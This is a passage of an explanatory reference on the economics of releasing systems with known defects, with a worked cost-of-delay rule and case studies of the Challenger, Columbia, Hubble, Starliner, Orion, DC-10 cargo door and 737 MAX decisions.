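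WannaCry also spread from one machine to others, so an organisation that neglected to patch its machines endangered people who had no dealings with it. Neither that organisation nor Microsoft had to pay for all the damage.

*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* found that making vendors pay for users' losses is often inefficient. A liable vendor may invest more in security, but it also tends to limit its liability by raising its price so that fewer people use the software. The study favours making the vendor share the cost of patching where there is a high risk of zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Where that risk is low, it recommends security standards, because vendors would otherwise have too little reason to make software secure.

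*Patching the Cloud* points out that a vendor that runs the software on its own servers bears a larger share of the costs of defects than one whose customers run their own copies. This gives it a reason to release later. But it can also correct everyone's version at once, which is a reason to release earlier, so it isn't obvious which vendor should be more cautious.

### When nobody can undo the release

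Releasing first and fixing later assumes that problems can still be fixed after release. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, both published in 1974, study irreversible decisions. The usual example is building on wild land. Leaving a valley alone for a year keeps the option to build on it, but once developers have built there, they can't restore it after learning how much people valued it.

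Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise what these economists proved. For an all-or-nothing choice, it is best to delay, even at some cost, if future benefits are uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance of learning more. That chance adds value to keeping the choice open, which a comparison of average outcomes alone would miss, but the result does not mean that one should wait whatever the cost.

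Delaying a launch can be worthwhile even when launching now has a positive expected value. Suppose a launch is worth $10 million, but a known defect has a 5 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of $150 million. The expected loss is $7.5 million, so launching now is worth $2.5 million on average. A month's delay would cost $1 million and allow a test that shows for certain whether the defect is dangerous. If it is, the organisation cancels the launch. Otherwise it launches and gains $10 million. Waiting is therefore worth 95 percent of $10 million minus the $1 million cost of delay, or $8.5 million on average.

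If the test could not reveal anything, the organisation should launch at once, because waiting a month would cost $1 million and leave the risk unchanged. Only what people learn during a delay can justify its cost. An organisation that postpones a launch without a plan to investigate the defect pays for the delay without getting this benefit.

The example uses only averages, so it doesn't depend on risk aversion. Narain and colleagues also separate risk aversion from the irreversibility effect. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes ordinary business investment in similar terms. A firm usually can't recover what it has spent, but it can often put off spending until it knows more about prices and costs.

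Firms can often give a new version to 1 percent of their users before giving it to everyone. Narain and colleagues define the effect for such gradual choices too. In their definition, a decision-maker chooses a level of activity, receives information, and chooses again within the limits set by the first choice. The effect holds if the prospect of better information never makes the first choice less flexible. For a release that can't be withdrawn, this means that the more the organisation expects to learn soon, the smaller its first release should be.

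Economists disagree about how general this effect is. Larry Epstein argued in 1980 that it can fail when today's choice also changes the value of tomorrow's. His example was a firm that must decide how much machinery to buy before it knows the price of its product, and can adjust only its workforce afterwards. Depending on how easily workers can replace machines, the prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to buy more machinery instead of less. Narain and colleagues reply that some apparent exceptions result from defining flexibility too narrowly, and that the two real exceptions they identify are special cases with little practical importance.

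Delaying a release to resolve a test finding, like releasing, can be irreversible. A spacecraft bound for Mars that misses its launch window must wait about 26 months for the next. The organisation also learns nothing by waiting if the defect appears only in use, as with software errors that in-house testers can't reproduce. In such cases, a small release that the organisation can withdraw may leave it more options than further testing would.

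### A rule for a single finding

A simple rule can combine these considerations. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. Deferring a finding is cheaper than fixing it first when

*d × T > p × [h × (t₁ + t₂) + L] + c*

The left side is the cost of waiting, where *d* is the cost of each day of delay and *T* is the number of days needed to fix the defect before release. On the right, *p* is the chance that the defect causes harm and *h* is the harm per day, which lasts through the feedback delay, *t₁*, and the repair time, *t₂*. *L* is the irreversible loss, and *c* is any extra cost of repairing the defect after release.

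In the three cases below, fixing the defect before release would take 10 days at $100,000 a day, so waiting costs $1 million. Fixing it after release costs nothing extra.

| Case | Calculation | Expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stops after 3 days and is reversible | 0.2 × $50,000 × 3 | $30,000 | Defer |
| Same defect, harm stops after 400 days | 0.2 × $50,000 × 400 | $4 million | Wait |
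| Unlikely but irreversible loss of $500 million, ignoring daily harm | 0.01 × $500 million | $5 million | Wait |

The first two cases have the same defect, chance of harm and daily damage, and differ only in how long the harm continues. The better choice changes at 100 days. Launch reviewers who rate defects by severity alone would treat both cases the same.

In the third case, the defect is one-twentieth as likely to do harm, but delaying the release to fix it is still cheaper. The organisation should release first and fix later only if the chance of the loss is below 1 in 500. The GPT-4o update was closer to the first case, and a shuttle launch is closer to the third.

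In the 400-day case, engineers begin the repair only after someone notices the harm. But the organisation already knows about a deferred finding, so it can start the ten-day repair on the day it releases the product. If every user then receives the repair promptly, the harm lasts ten days at most, the expected loss falls to $100,000, and deferring becomes the cheaper choice. Postponing a fix to a definite date can therefore be sensible even when waiting for a complaint would not be. This works only if engineers can reach the system after deployment and the organisation does not neglect the scheduled repair.

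A short test may be better than either launching or waiting the full ten days. In the third case, suppose a one-day test could show for certain whether the defect would cause the loss. The test would cost $100,000 in delay, and there is a 1 percent chance that it would lead to the $1 million repair. The total expected cost is $110,000, compared with $1 million for fixing the defect regardless and an expected loss of $5 million from launching with it.

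Applying the rule to one finding at a time can give the wrong answer, because engineers may be able to fix many defects during a single delay. If there were forty findings like the one in the first case, each would carry an expected loss of $30,000, so none alone would justify a $1 million delay. Their combined expected loss would be $1.2 million, so waiting would be cheaper if separate teams could fix all forty during the same ten days.

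The most serious weakness is that people disagree about *p*. For the shuttle's boosters, estimates ranged from 1 in 40 to 1 in 10,000. With an irreversible loss of $500 million, the expected loss is therefore anywhere from $12.5 million down to $50,000. A $1 million delay is clearly worth accepting at the higher figure but not at the lower one. A manager who wants to launch can choose a low estimate, and the calculation will look just as rigorous. When nobody has a good estimate, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

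The answer also depends on whose losses the organisation counts. In the third case, a firm that expects to pay only a tenth of the $500 million has an expected loss of $500,000. It saves money by deferring the fix, while people outside the firm bear an expected loss of $4.5 million.

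## Accident investigations in spaceflight

Deciding whether to release a system with a known defect requires estimating how likely the defect is to cause harm. In spaceflight, engineers usually have to base this estimate on a few tests and flights. Accident investigators obtain memos, charts and testimony that would otherwise stay private, so they can often show how the engineers made the estimate. They have done this for the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, which were lost with their crews; the Hubble Space Telescope, which astronauts had to repair in orbit; and Boeing's Starliner capsule, which returned without its crew. The Orion capsule's heat shield received similar scrutiny before astronauts flew with it, and they returned safely.

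### Challenger

Each of Challenger's boosters was a stack of steel segments, with a main rubber seal and a backup in every joint. In 1977 the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The case was strong enough, but the pressure bent the joint's metal faces apart, whereas the designers had calculated that it would press them together. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the gap at the main seal opened by as much as 0.052 inches.

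Thiokol reported the result to NASA's Marshall centre but doubted that it mattered, and scheduled no further tests. Marshall's engineers thought it mattered a great deal. A January 1978 memo warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", and the Commission found no reply to it. In 1979 two Marshall engineers took the data to a seal manufacturer, whose staff thought the seal was being used beyond what it was designed for. No record shows that anyone told Thiokol about the visit.

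The shuttle first flew in April 1981. On its second flight, that November, hot gas burned a main seal for the first time. The next flight readiness review did not discuss the damage.

For a while the argument for flying was that the backup seal would hold if the main one failed. By 1982 further tests had convinced Marshall's managers that the backup could lose contact once the joint bent, and in December they reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. Shuttle rules required one, so NASA issued a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied this. Glynn Lunney, who then managed the shuttle programme, testified that he had approved the waiver still assuming that the joint would have a working backup most of the time, despite the new classification.

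The leak test for the seals in the Space Shuttle's boosters made seal damage worse. Technicians pumped air between the two seals in a joint, and the air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the seals from the burning fuel. At launch, hot gas shot through the holes. Thiokol and NASA understood this but still raised the test pressure. They had a sound reason, because at low pressure the putty could hide a leaking seal. In the nozzle joint, near the bottom of the booster, 12 percent of flights had seal damage when technicians tested at 50 pounds per square inch, compared with 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200.

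On 24 January 1985 the shuttle launched with its seals at 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. Soot got past the main seals in two segment joints, and for the first time heat reached a backup seal. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely, that the next flight might show the same damage, and that the condition was acceptable. Its analysis was 18 pages long at one of the lower-level reviews but only one page at the top-level review, with no mention of temperature. On that page, Thiokol justified the risk partly by "redundancy", more than two years after NASA had decided that it could not rely on the joint's backup seal.

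Thiokol then tested the rubber by squeezing seals between metal plates and moving the plates apart to mimic a joint opening. At 100°F the seal stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered when technicians stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real launch, Thiokol expected the backup seal to work reliably only in the first 0.17 seconds. The result was alarming, but it could not prove that a cold launch would fail, because shuttles had flown safely at 75°F, a temperature at which the test seal had also lost contact.

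The worst damage so far came from a flight in April 1985. When Thiokol took the nozzle joint apart in June, it found that the main seal had never sealed. Gas had burned away 0.171 inches of it and begun to burn the backup seal. The engineers' model had put the maximum erosion of the main seal at 0.090 inches. Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint remained in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to believe that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy told the Commission that the constraint required the problem to be addressed at each flight readiness review. He waived it for six flights in a row, so in practice a finding meant to block launches became an item to address at each review.

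Mulloy reasoned that the low-pressure leak check had missed a bad seal and that testing at 200 pounds would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why he still trusted the erosion model for the segment joints when the same kind of model had just failed for the nozzle. He replied that technicians already tested the segment joints at the higher pressure. But the Commission's table of seal damage shows that gas got past a main nozzle seal on two of the six later flights he allowed under waivers, although technicians had tested both joints at 200 pounds.

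Challenger's last flight had no waiver on record. Mulloy testified that staff had wrongly marked the problem as closed, so nobody raised it at the review. The dates fit this explanation poorly, because the top-level review took place on 15 January 1986 and the entry marking the problem closed is dated 23 January. A December entry recorded only that Thiokol had asked for it to be closed.

Even some people who should have been told about the fault did not know about it. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known that the joint had no dependable backup. John Young, who headed the astronaut office, called it "the secret seal".

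On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. That evening the company advised NASA not to launch with the seals below 53°F, the lowest temperature in its experience. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the teleconference that followed from the testimony of people on both sides.

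The evidence against launching in the cold was limited. Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly described jet-black soot behind the seals after the cold launch of 1985. Someone answered that soot had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F, and when NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Mulloy cited two tests in which a seal had worked at 30°F, though in a test rig rather than a real joint. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

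NASA and Thiokol disagreed about what the existing rules allowed. Allan McDonald, speaking for Thiokol at the launch site, understood that the motor was qualified for 40 to 90°F and asked how NASA could accept anything colder. Mulloy said that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because even several hours at 100 below zero would barely cool such a large mass of fuel.

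George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, its most senior manager present, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then changed his position.

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it tried to prove that the motor would not work, and could not. He realised only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed. Boisjoly noticed this too. Feynman pointed out that nobody could have proved that the motor would not work, because five of the joints held the next day. A proof that every joint would fail would have been wrong, even though one failure was enough to destroy the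 shuttle.

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy telephoned Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, and warned him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of rough seas. Mulloy did not mention the argument over the seals, which he considered settled and a matter for his own level of management.

The joint temperature at Challenger's launch was 31°F, according to the Rogers Commission's table, and all seven people on board died. The Commission concluded that the decision-makers would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. That conclusion is somewhat at odds with its finding that the August 1985 briefing at NASA headquarters was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Headquarters had heard much of the joint's history and kept flying. It did not know that the contractor's engineers had opposed this particular launch, which seems the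 more important gap in its knowledge.

### Columbia

NASA originally required that the shuttle's fuel tank not shed debris. But from the first flight onwards, pieces of insulating foam came off the tank and damaged the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Engineers photographed the damage after each landing, counted the marks and replaced tiles.

Shuttles kept returning with foam damage that technicians could repair, and managers used this to justify further flights. They stopped treating foam strikes as a safety issue and began treating them as a maintenance matter that affected how long it took to prepare for the next flight. In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke away from the ramp where a strut joined the tank and hit one of the boosters. Investigators later confirmed that foam had come off the same place on at least five earlier flights. Managers asked the tank project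 to find the cause but did not class the event as a flight anomaly, and they let two more shuttles launch before the answer was due.

The second was Columbia, in January 2003. Foam from the same place struck its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

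The accident board noted that engineers had once again had to prove that a situation was unsafe. The board also had foam fired at the type of wing panel struck in the accident, and it tore a hole about 16 inches across. NASA's experience of foam strikes was mostly of damage to tiles, but the foam in the accident hit the hard carbon panels on the wing's front edge, so the shuttle's long record of surviving strikes elsewhere was little guide to the danger.

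### Hubble

The error in Hubble's mirror came from a faulty measurement, and the people who dismissed the evidence of it did not expect a disaster. Perkin-Elmer polished the mirror between 1980 and 1981, using an optical instrument called a reflective null corrector to check its shape. If the shape was right, the instrument turned the mirror's reflection into a simple pattern of straight lines. But technicians had set one of the instrument's lenses 1.3 millimetres out of position, so the polishers gave the mirror a very smooth surface of the wrong shape, too flat at the edge by about two thousandths of a millimetre.

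Two other instruments showed the error. One imitated the light from a perfect mirror to check that the main, reflective instrument was set up correctly, and the pattern came out curved. The other measured the curvature at the mirror's centre and also showed a distortion. The optics staff who dismissed these results thought the reflective instrument was the most accurate of the three, so they blamed any disagreement on the other two.

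The other instruments were less precise, but that was a poor reason to dismiss their results. The error was much larger than their imprecision, so they could detect it. They also worked in different ways, so both were unlikely to develop the same fault. NASA's board of inquiry criticised the firm for relying on a single instrument without an independent check, and NASA for not noticing. NASA had also decided against testing the assembled telescope before launch, largely because of the cost.

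The flaw could be corrected because NASA had designed Hubble for astronauts to service, and because Perkin-Elmer's successor still had the faulty instrument, set up as it had been in 1981. Investigators could measure the misplaced lens and work out the mirror's actual shape. In December 1993 a shuttle crew made five spacewalks to repair the telescope. They installed a new camera with the correction built into its optics, and a device called COSTAR that used small mirrors to correct the light entering three other instruments. The repair gave Hubble the sharp focus its designers had intended.

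### Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station under NASA's Commercial Crew Program. NASA buys this service from both Boeing and SpaceX so that it will not depend on one company. Both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights had trouble with their thrusters, the small engines that steer the capsule.

On the first flight, in December 2019, a software error gave the capsule the wrong mission time. Aerospace America reported that the capsule fired its thrusters at the wrong moment and used so much fuel that it could not reach the station. Ten thrusters also failed. NASA classed the flight as a "high visibility close call" and announced a review of Boeing's workplace culture. The second flight was due in 2021, but 13 of 24 valves in the propulsion system stuck shut during the countdown. Boeing replaced the whole service module, the section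 that holds the main thrusters. The capsule flew again in May 2022 and reached the station, but three more thrusters failed on the way.

NASA and Boeing knew about these failures. In a letter to staff published by NASASpaceflight (2026), Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, wrote that their investigations often stopped at the immediate cause and treated that, or accepted the fault as an unexplained anomaly. He added that some got even the immediate cause wrong. Confidence was high after the second flight. SpaceX had to upgrade its capsule's abort thrusters between its uncrewed and crewed tests, but an official quoted in Foust's *Boeing’s commercial crew vehicle is finally (almost) ready for crew* saw no need for comparable work on Starliner.

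More warnings came before the crewed launch. Helium, which pushes fuel to the thrusters, was leaking. Engineers also discovered that the propulsion system did not meet NASA's requirement that it be able to perform the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit even after two failures. This weakness dated from early in the design, according to SpaceQ's (2026) summary of the investigation.

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on 5 June 2024. As they approached the station, five thrusters shut down and the capsule briefly lost full control of its movement. The crew and controllers recovered four of the five thrusters and docked. Seven of the eight helium lines in the service module leaked during the mission.

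Starliner astronauts Wilmore and Williams were due to stay 8 to 14 days but stayed for months while engineers fired thrusters on the ground and argued about the results. NASA decided to bring the capsule back without them. The Space Review quotes Ken Bowersox, a senior NASA official: "we just don't know how much we can use the thrusters" before a problem occurs. The capsule landed safely in September 2024, but a thruster on the crew module failed during the descent, leaving the module's thruster system with no spare capacity. Wilmore and Williams came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

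NASA set up an independent team in February 2025 to investigate the Starliner flight. When it released the team's report on 19 February 2026, NASA reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Michigan Public (2026) noted that this category includes Challenger, Columbia and the Apollo 1 fire, although nobody was hurt on Starliner. The flight qualified because the capsule had lost control near the station and because the cost was about a hundred times the threshold.

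The team found that engineers had not fully understood the earlier thruster problems, that corrective action was incomplete and that the flight rationale was inadequate. Boeing had allowed the propulsion system to operate outside its qualified limits. NASA had chosen a contract that gave it little insight into the design, so it could not properly judge what it was accepting. Starliner is a mixed case because the thruster failures were known and deferred, but NASA did not understand some of the gaps in testing at the time.

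NASA and Boeing scheduled more than thirty launch attempts between them, and the investigators found that the schedule pressure of always being a short time from launch wore people out. It also restricted the work they could do to reduce risk, since a long test programme never fits into the few weeks before a launch. Engineers can use a delay to investigate only if managers expect it to be long enough, so a series of short delays can add up to years without giving them that time.

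The team also found that people argued for Starliner when they should have been examining it. Witnesses described a widespread belief that managers of the Commercial Crew Program "could only succeed if Starliner launched". The wish to keep two providers influenced technical discussions. Staff saw leaders at NASA and Boeing as too tolerant of risk and dismissive of dissent, and NASA engineers outside the programme felt shut out of important decisions. While the astronauts were on the station, disagreement about how to bring them home led to what the investigators called unprofessional conduct. Afterwards, concern for the programme's reputation influenced the decision not to declare a mishap, and the programme at first investigated itself.

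Isaacman wrote that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds". He had reasons to be severe, because he was a new administrator describing decisions made under his predecessors and had commanded two private flights on SpaceX capsules. But the investigators completed their report in November 2025, before he took office, so its findings do not depend on him. Boeing didn't dispute the findings, and said it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and changed its culture.

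The technical explanation is still less certain than the organisational one. The team thought the most likely causes of the thruster failures were oxidiser partly vaporising, Teflon parts bulging in the valves and restricting the flow, and heavy demand from the guidance system. NASA had not established a root cause when it released the report. Isaacman ruled out another crewed flight until engineers understood and corrected the causes and fully qualified the propulsion system, whereas in 2024 the thruster problem had not blocked launch. In a later review, NASA's inspector general recorded that Boeing was still not certified to fly crews, after six years of delays.

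### Orion's heat shield

NASA handled the damage to Orion's heat shield differently during the same period. The Artemis I capsule had landed safely in December 2022, and instruments inside showed that a crew would have been comfortable, so NASA could easily have argued that the damage was acceptable.

NASA spent about two years looking for the cause of the cracking in the Artemis I heat shield. Ground tests before the flight had missed the problem because they heated samples faster than the real re-entry did, which quickly made the surface porous and let gas escape. Artemis I descended into the atmosphere, rose again and then made its final descent. Gas became trapped in the shield during the gentler heating between the two descents. When engineers reproduced that heating in a test facility, the material cracked. A few patches of the Artemis I shield had been more porous from the start, and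 those had not cracked in flight.

By the time NASA announced this explanation in December 2024, its inspector general had published photographs of the damage, an independent panel had reviewed the investigation, and the astronauts who would depend on the next shield knew what had happened to the last one. In 1986, by contrast, the head of the astronaut office had not heard that the booster joint lacked a backup.

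NASA's case for keeping the shield on Artemis II relied on this explanation, because the shorter re-entry path would help only if NASA had identified the cause correctly. Charles Camarda objected to flying that path for the first time with a crew aboard. His objection had some merit, since NASA had already drawn a wrong conclusion about this material from ground tests once.

Artemis II lost much less char, as NASA had predicted. The explanation for the shuttle's nozzle seals also led to a prediction that a stronger leak check would ensure a working main seal, but NASA kept flying after gas got past two main seals.

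A single safe flight can't show that the risk was low. If the shield had had a 1 in 20 chance of failing disastrously, Artemis II would still have had a 19 in 20 chance of coming home safely. The case that the decision was reasonable rests on the work done before the flight. Engineers had found a cause, reproduced it and changed the flight to avoid it, and people outside the project had checked their reasoning.

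### NASA's reforms after 1986 and 2003

The Rogers Commission titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program", and many of its recommendations were about who should be told of a problem. NASA reviewed its lists of critical parts, brought more astronauts into management and set up a safety office at headquarters that reported to the administrator. It also redesigned the booster joint, adding a third seal, heaters and a metal lip that stopped the joint's faces from bending apart. The shuttle did not fly again until September 1988.

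The new joint worked, and no booster joint failed in the 110 flights that followed. The reforms did much less to address the next slow-growing problem, foam strikes. While NASA watched the seals carefully, it came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter rather than a safety issue, in the same way it had come to accept seal damage. Columbia's accident board found that safety staff still depended on the programmes they were supposed to check for both money and information. NASA had fixed the failed part and reorganised the offices responsible for it, but it could still treat repeated survival as evidence of safety.

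NASA went further after 2003, introducing the independent technical authorities that its rules still require and creating an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests. Crews began to inspect the shuttle's heat protection in orbit, and NASA planned how to rescue them if they found serious damage.

On the first flight under the new arrangements, in July 2005, the tank shed a large piece of foam despite two years of work on it. Managers grounded the fleet for a year and removed the part of the tank that had shed the foam, although the piece had missed the shuttle and they could have treated it as another harmless event.

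When NASA prepared to fly the shuttle again in July 2006, its chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned another area of foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch anyway. The two men put their dissent in writing but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well. As in 1986, NASA had launched with a known defect over the objections of senior engineers, but this time the person who accepted the risk knew about the objections and the crew had a refuge.

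Starliner shows how much those reforms relied on NASA knowing its own hardware. A technical authority needs enough information to find the weak points in a flight rationale, and under the Starliner contract much of that information stayed with Boeing or its subcontractors. NASA reviewed Boeing's culture after the first test flight, but the culture that investigators later criticised most was partly NASA's own. SpaceQ reported that when reporters asked about the Artemis rocket in February 2026, NASA officials said the agency owned much of that design and supervised its subcontractors more closely. Orion's heat shield fits that distinction, because NASA's engineers could cut up the damaged shield and test it themselves.

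The contract is only part of the explanation. NASA knew that thrusters had failed on both uncrewed flights, and it could see without Boeing's design files that nobody had explained why. Its rules required a written rationale for accepting the risk, and there was one. The investigators judged it inadequate, a problem that rules about signatures and reporting lines can't prevent.

NASA was more cautious about Starliner's return than about its launch, though many of the same people were involved in both decisions. It launched the capsule in June 2024 despite unexplained thruster failures, but by late August uncertainty about the same thrusters led it to keep the crew off the capsule. Those who wanted to use Starliner once again had to show it was safe. The failures near the station had made the danger much harder to discount, and senior officials from outside the programme took part in the decision.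 Caution was also easier by then, because the astronauts could wait on the station for a SpaceX capsule. Before the launch, the only alternative had been to further delay a programme that was already years late.

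## Accident investigations in aviation

NASA decided for itself whether astronauts would return in Starliner, but no single organisation has that much control over an airliner. One company designs it, others build parts of it, a regulator certifies it and airlines fly it. A finding can therefore go unresolved because the people who know about it expect someone else to act, or expect to have to pay for the fix if they raise it. Two well-documented cases are the cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in the 1970s and the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX.

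When someone finds a defect in an American airliner already in service, the manufacturer can send airlines a service bulletin, which recommends a repair. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can make the repair a legal requirement by issuing an airworthiness directive.

### The DC-10 cargo door

The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, so the pressure inside the aircraft pushed against the latches. On the rear door, an electric motor drove four latches around rollers on the sill. A worker then pulled down a handle, which slid a locking pin behind each latch and closed a small vent door. If the pins could not move into place, the handle was supposed to stick and leave the vent door open, preventing the aircraft from pressurising.

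The cabin floor was strong enough only while the air pressure above and below it was about equal. If the hold suddenly lost pressure, the cabin air would push the floor down. The cables that controlled the tail ran through the floor beams.

In 1970, a DC-10 cargo door blew open during pressure tests on the ground and the cabin floor collapsed. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reported that FAA inspectors knew a hatch had blown off during certification tests and that the agency ordered a correction. McDonnell Douglas added a vent door but left the floor and control cables unchanged. The correction was weak because the vent door moved with the handle, so a strong enough pull could bend the linkage and close both with the locking pins still out of place.

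The DC-10 entered service in 1971, and three airlines soon reported that the latch motors were failing to close the doors. On 30 May 1972 McDonnell Douglas issued a service bulletin recommending thicker wiring to give the motors more power. Its stated reason was that workers had to latch the doors by hand, which delayed flights. The bulletin gave airlines no reason to treat the change as urgent, and American Airlines had not yet made it when one of its DC-10s left Detroit on 12 June.

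According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report *American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973), a ramp worker could not close the rear door's handle and forced it with his knee. He noticed that the vent door was crooked and showed it to a mechanic, who let the aircraft leave. The cockpit warning light stayed off. At about 11,750 feet, over Windsor, Ontario, the door blew out and part of the floor collapsed, jamming the rudder and cutting off control of the tail engine.

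The crew landed safely, and the 11 injuries among the 67 people on board were minor. Luckily, the captain, Bryce McCormick, had worried about losing the aircraft's normal controls and had spent hours in a simulator practising without them, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts. It was also lucky that no passengers were in the lounge on the section of floor that fell.

Tests after the accident showed that a force of about 120 pounds could stow the handle without engaging the pins and bend the mechanism enough to turn off the warning light, so one hard pull could defeat all the safeguards. On 6 July the NTSB publicly recommended making it physically impossible to close the handle unless the pins were in place. It also recommended vents between the cabin and the rear hold, so that the floor would survive if a door opened.

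The FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flying hours and would make the manufacturer's changes within 300 hours. He said complete venting might not be feasible but the agency would consider it.

FAA staff had already written an airworthiness directive when McDonnell Douglas proposed sending out service bulletins instead. By the FAA's later account, it agreed and never released the directive. This became known as the "gentleman's agreement". *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article, attributes the agreement to the FAA's double duty at the time to ensure safety and to promote the aviation industry. The bulletins covered nearly the same work, but a directive would have been public at a time when Lockheed was selling a rival aircraft in a market that could not support both.

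### Who would pay for the door

Convair, a division of General Dynamics, built the DC-10's cargo doors under contract to McDonnell Douglas. On 27 June 1972 Dan Applegate, who led Convair's engineering work on the project, wrote a memo to his superiors. He cited the 1970 test and warned that cargo doors would come open at some point in the DC-10's twenty or more years of service. He expected this to destroy aircraft. He thought the latch changes were inadequate and wanted Convair to press McDonnell Douglas for a better design.

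Convair's managers never passed on the warning. Under a "reliance clause" in its contract, Convair had to raise objections during the design stage or pay for any changes it requested later. Finished DC-10s were already leaving the factory, and *DC-10 Case* explains that Convair risked having to pay to alter all of them if it raised the problem then.

By keeping quiet, Convair risked a share of the blame for an accident that might never happen. Applegate understood that this was also a financial risk, and he began the memo with his concern about Convair's long-term liability. But Convair would have to pay for repairs immediately, while the losses from a crash were uncertain and would fall mostly on others. The clause that created this problem was meant to encourage early objections, but it also made it expensive to object later, when the most useful evidence often arrives.

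Design News' *Designed for Disaster* also attributes the silence to Convair's managers assuming that McDonnell Douglas already knew. They were largely right. McDonnell Douglas had seen the floor collapse in 1970, and the NTSB publicly recommended stronger protection within ten days of the memo. Applegate's memo is the most quoted document in the case, but keeping it inside Convair probably made less difference than that suggests, because the people who could order a redesign had the essential facts without it.

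### Paris, 1974

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 took off from Paris for London, full of passengers who had been forced to change their plans by a strike. At about 11,000 feet its rear cargo door blew out. The floor collapsed and severed the controls to the tail, and the aircraft crashed in the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, contrasts the heavily loaded floor at Paris with the lightly loaded one at Windsor, where the same failure had a better outcome partly because of where passengers happened to be sitting.

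After the Windsor accident, McDonnell Douglas issued a bulletin calling for a support plate to stop anyone forcing the door handle. Factory records listed the plate as fitted to the Turkish aircraft, but investigators found that it was missing. Other adjustments to the door were wrong, so the handle would go down without unusual force and the warning light would go out too early. The door also had a small window for checking the pins, added under another bulletin, but it was too narrow to see through easily, and nobody looked through it on the day of the accident.

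The French commission of inquiry criticised the decision to rely on bulletins and recommended using directives whenever safety was seriously at risk, "whatever the financial repercussions" (*8/1976 Turkish Airlines DC-10, TC-JAV, 3 March 1974*, Britain's 1976 reissue of the French report). The FAA later noted that a directive might not have saved this aircraft, because its records already showed the work as complete.

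That is a fair defence of the decision about the door, but it doesn't apply to the floor. Better vents could have kept the controls working even with a badly closed door and a false maintenance record. The FAA had the recommendation on vents for 20 months and left it under consideration.

Four days after the crash, the FAA ordered the door changes by telegram. The order (*AD 74-08-04*, 1975) enforced bulletins from 1972 and required airlines to make the first of the changes "prior to further flight". Later that month the FAA required a new locking system, and in 1975 it ordered airlines to protect the floors of every wide-body airliner then in service, including those made by Boeing, Lockheed and Airbus. Floor protection, which had seemed possibly infeasible for one model, was now compulsory for its competitors too, so no manufacturer would be at a commercial disadvantage from being the only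 one to add it.

A binding order to fix a defect can leave it in service until the deadline. In 1987 a cargo door came partly open on a Pan Am Boeing 747. The FAA issued a directive the next year but gave airlines at least 18 months to strengthen the locks. In February 1989, before the deadline, a cargo door tore off a United Airlines 747 near Honolulu and nine passengers were lost at sea. The FAA then cut the deadline to 30 days.

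### What the 737 MAX software did

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. Boeing kept the basic design of the 737, first certified in 1967, and fitted larger engines further forward on the wings. At steep nose-up angles, these engines tended to push the nose up further. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this, so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s and airlines would not have to retrain pilots in simulators.

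MCAS read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could raise the nose with switches on the control column, but MCAS could push it down again a few seconds later. To stop MCAS for good, they had to cut electric power to the stabiliser.

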